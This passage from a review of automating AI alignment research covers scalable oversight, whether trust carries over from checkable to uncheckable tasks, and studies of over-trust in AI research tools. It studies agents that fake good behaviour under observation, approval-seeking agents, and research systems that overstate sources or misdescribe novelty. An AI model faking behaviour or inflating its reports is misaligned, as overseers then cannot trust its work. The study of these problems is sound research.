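A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that even experimental science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules after releasing them, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. According to the commenter, one of the experiments had measured something else, but repeating them would only have confirmed both figures. An honesty test that measured a model's willingness to answer instead of its honesty would have the same problem.

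Carlsmith replied that coming up with the explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that an experiment can test it once someone has suggested it. The commenter objected that if you ask an AI whether a paper is missing something important, you can usually check any gap it names, but if it says the paper looks good, you can't check that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty also affects research on making AI more capable, so companies will have to deal with it anyway.

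The objection doesn't defeat Carlsmith's plan, but it means fewer results count as checked. If the program runs correctly, a passing score on an honesty test has been checked in one sense, but people still have to establish whether the test measures honesty. Much of the research that the plan would automate first depends on this. Carlsmith accepts that the last step is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of experimental evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for a human-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances.

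### When could people hand over?

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer (2025) asks when developers could stop relying on human oversight of the research altogether. Roughly, the agents would have to be more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires, and at least as trustworthy. Developers could test capability by training a model without recent safety research and seeing whether it rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an agent may behave well under observation only to pass the test.

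The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged this in the comments. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong about AI, with judges who always give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to write reassuring essays.

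Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat what people want to hear wouldn't work, and proposed moving in small steps. Developers would build an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it would build and check a successor that imitates six months of work, and the process would repeat for twelve months and eventually decades. Each system would have to judge only a slightly more capable successor. Another commenter doubted that several three-month researchers could do the work of one six-month researcher, since some thinking has to happen in sequence and much gets lost when one researcher hands over to another. Clymer conceded that this particular scheme was probably far from the best.

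More basically, Clymer claims that people can recognise good habits of reasoning even when they can't recognise right answers. On this view, if an agent revises its opinions in response to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, and isn't faking its good behaviour, people can let it work for a long time and trust the conclusions it reaches. This addresses Yudkowsky's challenge, because judges who are wrong about AI might still be able to tell careful reasoning from careless reasoning. But the argument depends heavily on the agent not faking. Another commenter pointed out that developers who train a model until a warning sign disappears may not know whether they have also removed the underlying problem.

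### Does a good record carry over?

Clymer and Carlsmith both rely on extending trust in an agent from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Whether that is justified depends on why the agent did well on the tasks that people could check.

Suppose an agent is either careful, meaning it tries to get the right answer, or approval-seeking, meaning it produces whatever will pass review. On tasks that reviewers can check perfectly, only right answers pass, so both kinds of agent do equally well. If both succeed at 99% of such tasks, a record of a thousand tasks is as likely to come from one as from the other. The record shows that the agent is competent but provides no evidence about which kind it is.

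Tasks that the reviewers can't check, but for which someone else has the answers, are much more informative. Suppose a careful agent gets 80% of these right and an approval-seeking one 50%. If the agent gets 16 out of 20 right, the result favours the careful kind by

(0.8 / 0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 47 to 1

Researchers can therefore learn more about the agent's aims from twenty tasks of this sort than from a thousand of the other. The numbers are invented, and real agents don't divide so neatly into two kinds, but researchers can run such tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts review work on tasks that only experts can judge, then checking their reviews against the experts' answers. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project whose results came out too late to be in their training data, and asking them to continue the work.

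Carlsmith proposes a test for cases where people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see how it does at level 2. Success there is some evidence that the model will also do well at level 3, though the evidence is weaker if level 3 requires a new kind of skill rather than more of the same kind. For example, an agent's success at writing harder and harder programs is little evidence that it can judge a model's honesty.

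Practice tasks that look similar to the real one can also mislead. Suppose a company wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The company can't grade those experiments, so it trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues note that the agent can then be no better than those tests. If a test wrongly counts refusals as honest answers, an agent that predicts its results perfectly has learned to count them the same way.

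Leike writes that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to train models on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His team's best guess is that more reasoning didn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had answers. He thinks people may manage without such progress, because much alignment research has measurable goals. For other areas, they could write detailed marking criteria and revise them whenever agents found a way to exploit them. This should work as long as people can recognise the exploits.

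### Breaking a judgement into parts

People could split a judgement they can't check into smaller ones they can, instead of relying on an agent's record. One AI might break the question down, or two AIs might debate it until they reach a single point that a person can decide. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

Some of the parts will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a different model matters. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the original, but they regard how often this is true as an open question. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the task.

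Reviewers can also judge every part of a safety assessment correctly but combine the parts incorrectly. Suppose a company has five safeguards, and reviewers have correctly established that each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all fail under the same conditions, it is 1 in 10. The individual estimates are correct in both cases, but the overall risk differs by a factor of 10,000. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way of handling this, because researchers designed them for arguments whose conclusion follows if every step is true.

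Some errors can be detected without an answer key or human judgement. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. An alignment team could ask two AI reviewers, in separate sessions, whether a set of results supports a conclusion and whether it supports the opposite. But models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one will pass this check. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes trained on both claims of each pair often made this kind of error, so training a system to be consistent may reduce its contradictions without making it right more often.

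Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. People could read a few studies carefully and would have fewer dependencies to work out. However, studies that preserved the original conclusions perfectly would also preserve any mistakes in them.

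### Claims that are unsafe to test

In most fields, researchers can settle doubts about an indirect test by running a more direct one. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains why alignment researchers often can't do this. More direct feedback is usually less safe. For example, a drug company can safely test a compound on cells in a dish, but the results may not predict what happens in a patient. Giving the compound to a patient would be more informative but could kill them.

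For research that makes AI more capable, the trade-off between safe and direct measurement is mild. Benchmarks are safe to run but somewhat indirect, and a company that wants a more direct measure can release a product and see whether it makes money. If the result is bad, the company loses money and perhaps gets sued, but it can try again. Researchers eventually learn the answer even to a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, because the models get better or worse. Griffin claims only that finding out whether this research has worked is usually safe, not that making AI more capable is safe.

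The most direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but if it did, nobody could correct the mistake. The safe tests all leave room for doubt. More computing power can let researchers run many more of these tests, but it can't remove that doubt.

This also affects Carlsmith's plan. Researchers can safely test scalable oversight methods on string theory or on planted mistakes, but those tests give direct feedback only about those tasks. Researchers can't test in advance whether the results support a claim about how a more capable model will behave when it has real power. Griffin therefore thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If they can't, agents could keep getting better at making models more capable while alignment research fell behind,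 even if people or AI could in principle have solved the alignment problem.

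## At which stages is over-trust or under-trust likely?

Most studies of AI in research measure either how much people trust it or how good its work is. A few provide evidence on both for scientists who use AI to read papers, choose ideas or analyse data. Hardly any of these involve alignment researchers, and several used models that are now out of date.

### Reading the literature

In Springer Nature's survey, PhD students were more comfortable with AI summarising papers than with any other use. But AI summaries tend to make findings sound stronger or more general than they are.

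Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened a result by dropping the limits on whom it applied to, changing it from the past tense to the present, or turning it into a recommendation. For example, a summary that dropped the limits might say that a drug helps patients when it helped 60% of the patients in a trial. For 100 medical articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

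If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is 1.9 times the experts' rate. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common. Some of the broader conclusions may be harmless, since Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether they were true. The Claude models they tested stayed close to the original abstracts.

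Newer systems still overstate their sources when they combine many papers into a report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven such systems on four sets of questions. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another looked for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. It found material overstatement in about a quarter of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, about half of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research.

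These ratings come from an AI judge, and the main comparison doesn't include reports by people, who may also smooth over conflicting evidence. One reason the systems do so may be that they don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages in its references. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion.

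When a researcher asks whether an idea is new, AI can also overstate how much of it earlier work covered. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the models' searches, and asked the models whether anyone had studied the questions. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it made this clear only 8% of the time and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question.

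All 40 questions were open, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. But the six systems Zyskind tested were also right 89% to 99% of the time on a set that included studied questions, with both kinds weighted equally. So they could usually distinguish open questions from studied ones, even though their ordinary answers obscured this. More capable models tended to have a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

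In the deception project, the team might drop its idea of rewarding consistent answers because a survey makes a loosely related paper sound like the same idea. Zyskind used other AI models in place of researchers and didn't test whether people would do this. The models almost never advised dropping a project, but they recommended explaining what was new about it more often after an unclear answer (84%) than after a clear one (23%).

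Checking names, years and citations, as researchers did in Gautam and Choi's sessions, won't catch most of these errors. A person or an AI has to open the cited paper. On the conference questions, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly answered the question. Of those claims, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately.

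### Choosing ideas

It is hard to tell whether a research idea is good before someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Each researcher got a random idea within their preferred topics and spent about 100 hours on it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with earlier scores for the proposals alone.

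| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The reviewers of the proposals had over-trusted the AI ideas, which scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower once people had tried them. With only 43 projects, the difference in final scores could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the table provides little evidence about current models' ideas. Reviewers' scores for proposals were mostly a weak guide to the scores of the finished projects, and that finding may still hold.

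Reviewers were harder on AI in a later study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study had six language models write research proposals using only papers published up to 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored a sample of both without being told which was which. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower than the human papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success, so good writing didn't win these reviewers over.

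However, the reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of the proposals and 39% of their reviews of the papers, and a dislike of AI may have lowered some scores. The human ideas also came from finished papers, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. Most of the models were small or cheap, and they didn't include the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely took the same approach. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's leading keywords in their fields, while human papers building on the same work covered 36.5%. Neither figure measures quality directly, because an idea can be good without resembling what people later publish. But in Zhong and colleagues' review, proposals that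 matched no human paper did worse on expected success than those that matched one.

If agents produce more ideas than people can read, people may want an AI to rank them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on puzzles from recent preprints, then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate the hypotheses. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, mostly in biology and medicine.

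The AI judges' ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 or less. Scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the AI judges gave nearly all ideas moderately high scores. The two AI judges that also scored the authors' own hypotheses rated them as less novel than the AI-generated ones. *HindSight* (2026) found that, among 200 AI-generated ideas, those an AI judge considered more novel were less likely to match later papers (ρ = −0.29).

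Bao and colleagues got better results by training a model on the scientists' ratings. It gives each hypothesis a score s, and the chance that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance. In biology, the trained model predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher for novelty 69% of the time, for feasibility 62% and for probability of being true 67%. Pairs of conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the reviewers were judging whole papers and nobody had trained them to predict each other. The model also learned what scientists like, which isn't the same as what turns out to be true.

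The language models rarely proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist. Human authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed it, none of the models did. If this carries over to alignment research, an agent may rarely suggest that a training method has no effect on deception and that the honesty score rose for some other reason.

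There were also signs of under-trust. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI hypotheses, even when both rated them equally highly. But everyone knew the hypotheses came from AI, and the survey had no human hypotheses for comparison, so senior scientists may be just as unwilling to work on a colleague's suggestion.

### Analysing data and weighing evidence

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own images of tissue. The biologists intended to check its work. When asked about ten stages of their analysis, they called inspection essential in 75 of 100 ratings. All ten thought an explanation and the code weren't enough if they couldn't see the result.

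About half of the inspections that the researchers recorded were glances. A glance can be enough. For example, one biologist who suspected a mistake compared the output with the raw data and found that the agent was right. Another looked at some unusually large cells in the results and concluded that they were normal for the tissue, but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding the cells' edges. The second biologist later named large cells as a reason to question a result.

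Nobody audited the analyses, so we don't know how many other errors got through. The biologists who inspected results more closely expected less help from AI (a correlation of −0.83), but with ten people we can't tell whether inspecting the results closely made them sceptical or the reverse.

Assessing an AI model's overall safety is more like the task in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), by Buck, Caesar and colleagues. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Gemini to write a report on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents. No experiment can settle the question, so they had to weigh conflicting observations and climate models.

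The assistant wrote a draft of 131 sentences, and the final report had 288. Buck and colleagues count 93.9% of the draft as retained, and 58.3% of the final report as new human content. The first figure counts a sentence as retained if its theme survives, even if the scientists reversed its claim, so it doesn't measure how many of the draft's claims they accepted. In two important corrections, the scientists contradicted the draft's claim of a "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, and lowered its confidence that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low. They also added evidence of stability that the draft had missed.

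A reader who knew less about ocean currents would probably have accepted the consensus claim. These scientists were leading experts who were deliberately testing the assistant in a study they co-authored, and none of them fully trusted it. People who use such a tool every day to meet deadlines may check less.

Readers' trust in a finished text can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning expertise abstracts written by people, by AI, or by people and then edited by AI. The readers couldn't reliably tell them apart but were confident they could, and their guesses affected how they rated the abstracts. They rated the AI-edited abstracts best. The AI was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and text from current models would probably be harder to spot.

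### Estimating one's own speed

All the climate scientists thought the assistant had made them at least twice as fast, but the study had no control group, and people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

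The original slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the estimate unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they expected it to help with most. The original slowdown therefore doesn't show how current tools affect speed. But the trial is still good evidence that people can use AI for weeks and misjudge how it affects their work, even on something as easy to measure as time.

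### The eight stages compared

The table combines these studies with the evidence on delegation, checking and automated alignment research. Each cell has an M if someone has measured it on alignment work, an I if it is an inference from other research, or a U if it is unknown.

| Stage | Willingness to delegate | Measured performance | How well people can catch errors | Cost of a missed error | Likely direction of mistrust |
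|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | High (I) | Reports often overstate their sources (I) | Well for invented references, poorly for omissions and overstatement (I) | Moderate: a misdirected project (I) | Over-trust (I) |
| Decide what to work on | High for suggestions, low for the final choice (I) | Close to chance at picking the safety proposals experts prefer (M) | Poorly: experts barely agree before discussion (M) | High: months of work (I) | Unclear (U) |
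| Design | Low (I) | Agents' best methods beat human ideas on seven model faults (M) | Well if there are several good tests, poorly with only one (M) | High if others reuse a flawed test (I) | Under-trust in choosing experiments that a test can score (I) |
| Build | High (I) | Varies widely with the kind of code (I) | Well for crashes, less well for mistaken assumptions (I) | Usually low, but high for scoring code (I) | Under-trust in well-tested code, over-trust in untested assumptions (I) |
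| Run | High (I) | Good at monitoring training runs (I) | Well for crashes, poorly for silent faults (I) | Usually low: a repeated run (I) | Over-trust once monitoring becomes routine (I) |
| Analyse | High in use, low in stated comfort (I) | Agents often misread interpretability results (M) | Poorly without the raw data and expert knowledge (I) | High: a false conclusion (I) | Over-trust (I) |
| Communicate | High in use, low in stated comfort (I) | A climate draft overstated consensus (I) | Well for authors who know the results, poorly for other readers (I) | High if managers read only the summary (I) | Over-trust by readers (I) |
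| Assess overall safety | Unknown (U) | Unknown (U) | Probably poorly (I) | Very high: release of a dangerous model (I) | Over-trust (I) |

Only five of the 40 cells are marked M, and none of them covers willingness to delegate or the direction of mistrust. Nobody has measured how much harm missed errors do in alignment research either, so that column is based mostly on argument. It is unclear whether people are likely to over-trust or under-trust AI to decide what to work on, because the evidence conflicts. Reviewers overrated AI ideas in one study and marked them down in another, and the senior scientists' reluctance may have had nothing to do with AI.

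### Under-trust in choosing experiments

Researchers may be too reluctant to let AI choose the next experiment when a test can score the result. The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research problems, including training language models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The experts and models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent wrote and ran all the code, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

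Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 10 hours of computing where the expert needed 23. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The comparison was fairly demanding because the expert figure for each problem came from the best of at least two people's attempts. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' trial on alignment faults, agents that chose their own directions did as well as those that started from a human idea.

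Yet fewer than a third of the PhD students were comfortable with AI designing experiments, and Anthropic's staff kept for themselves the design decisions that required "taste". If the multiplier carries over to alignment research, a researcher who insists on choosing every experiment uses more than twice the computing time needed to reach the same score.

There are good objections to this. Jaffe and Sherburn, rather than the AI, chose the problems, and they deliberately picked ones with quick feedback and results that were easy to verify. On the less constrained task in InnovationEval, agents achieved only 15% of the gain from a human paper. The second-best model in *TasteVal*, Claude Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven problems it didn't refuse, but the interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. The surveys of students and staff date from 2025, and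 by September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, so some of the under-trust may have disappeared.

The objection most specific to alignment is that the score is only a proxy. The behavioural audits in Chen and colleagues' trial suggested that a higher score need not mean better behaviour. A researcher who won't delegate to an agent for this reason distrusts the test rather than the agent, and may be right to. Under-trust is therefore likely only where people have good reason to trust the test but still won't let an agent decide what to try next.

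### Over-trust in analysis and safety assessment

Over-trust is likely in analysis, even though half the PhD students were uncomfortable using AI for it. People can have little trust in a system and still trust it more than they should. Scientists use AI a great deal for data analysis, and they often can't tell from the output whether the analysis is right. The interpretability agents that Tan and colleagues tested often misread their own experiments, and someone who saw only the experiment and a confident explanation might well accept both.

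A safety assessment has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an AI-written assessment contains 20 main conclusions, and each has a 25% chance of being materially overstated, about the rate for the best systems in Singha Roy and colleagues' study. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 20 is materially overstated is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An assessor who checks three random conclusions against the sources, and catches any overstatement among them, will still find nothing wrong 42% of the time (0.75³) and may then accept the other 17. If the studies behind the conclusions share an assumption, the assessment can be overconfident even if it describes each study accurately.

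People may not over-trust AI at this stage, because they seem to be wary where it matters. The biologists wanted to inspect nearly everything, and the climate scientists corrected the draft's most serious claims. Those who assess the safety of a powerful model should be at least as careful, and outside reviewers may catch what they miss, as when METR rejected Anthropic's staff survey as evidence about risk. AI can also help with the checking. Zyskind's models rejected most of their own overstatements when they checked the papers again. Nobody has measured how much safety assessors rely on AI or how often its assessments are wrong, so over-trust at this stage is a prediction.

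Over-trust is still the more likely mistake, because people have fewer chances to correct it. The biologist who doubted a correct result compared it with the raw data and learned that the agent was right, but the one who accepted the oversized cells had no reason to look again. Safety assessors will also tend to go back to the evidence when they doubt a sound conclusion, but if they accept a false one, they may learn of the mistake only after the company has released the model.
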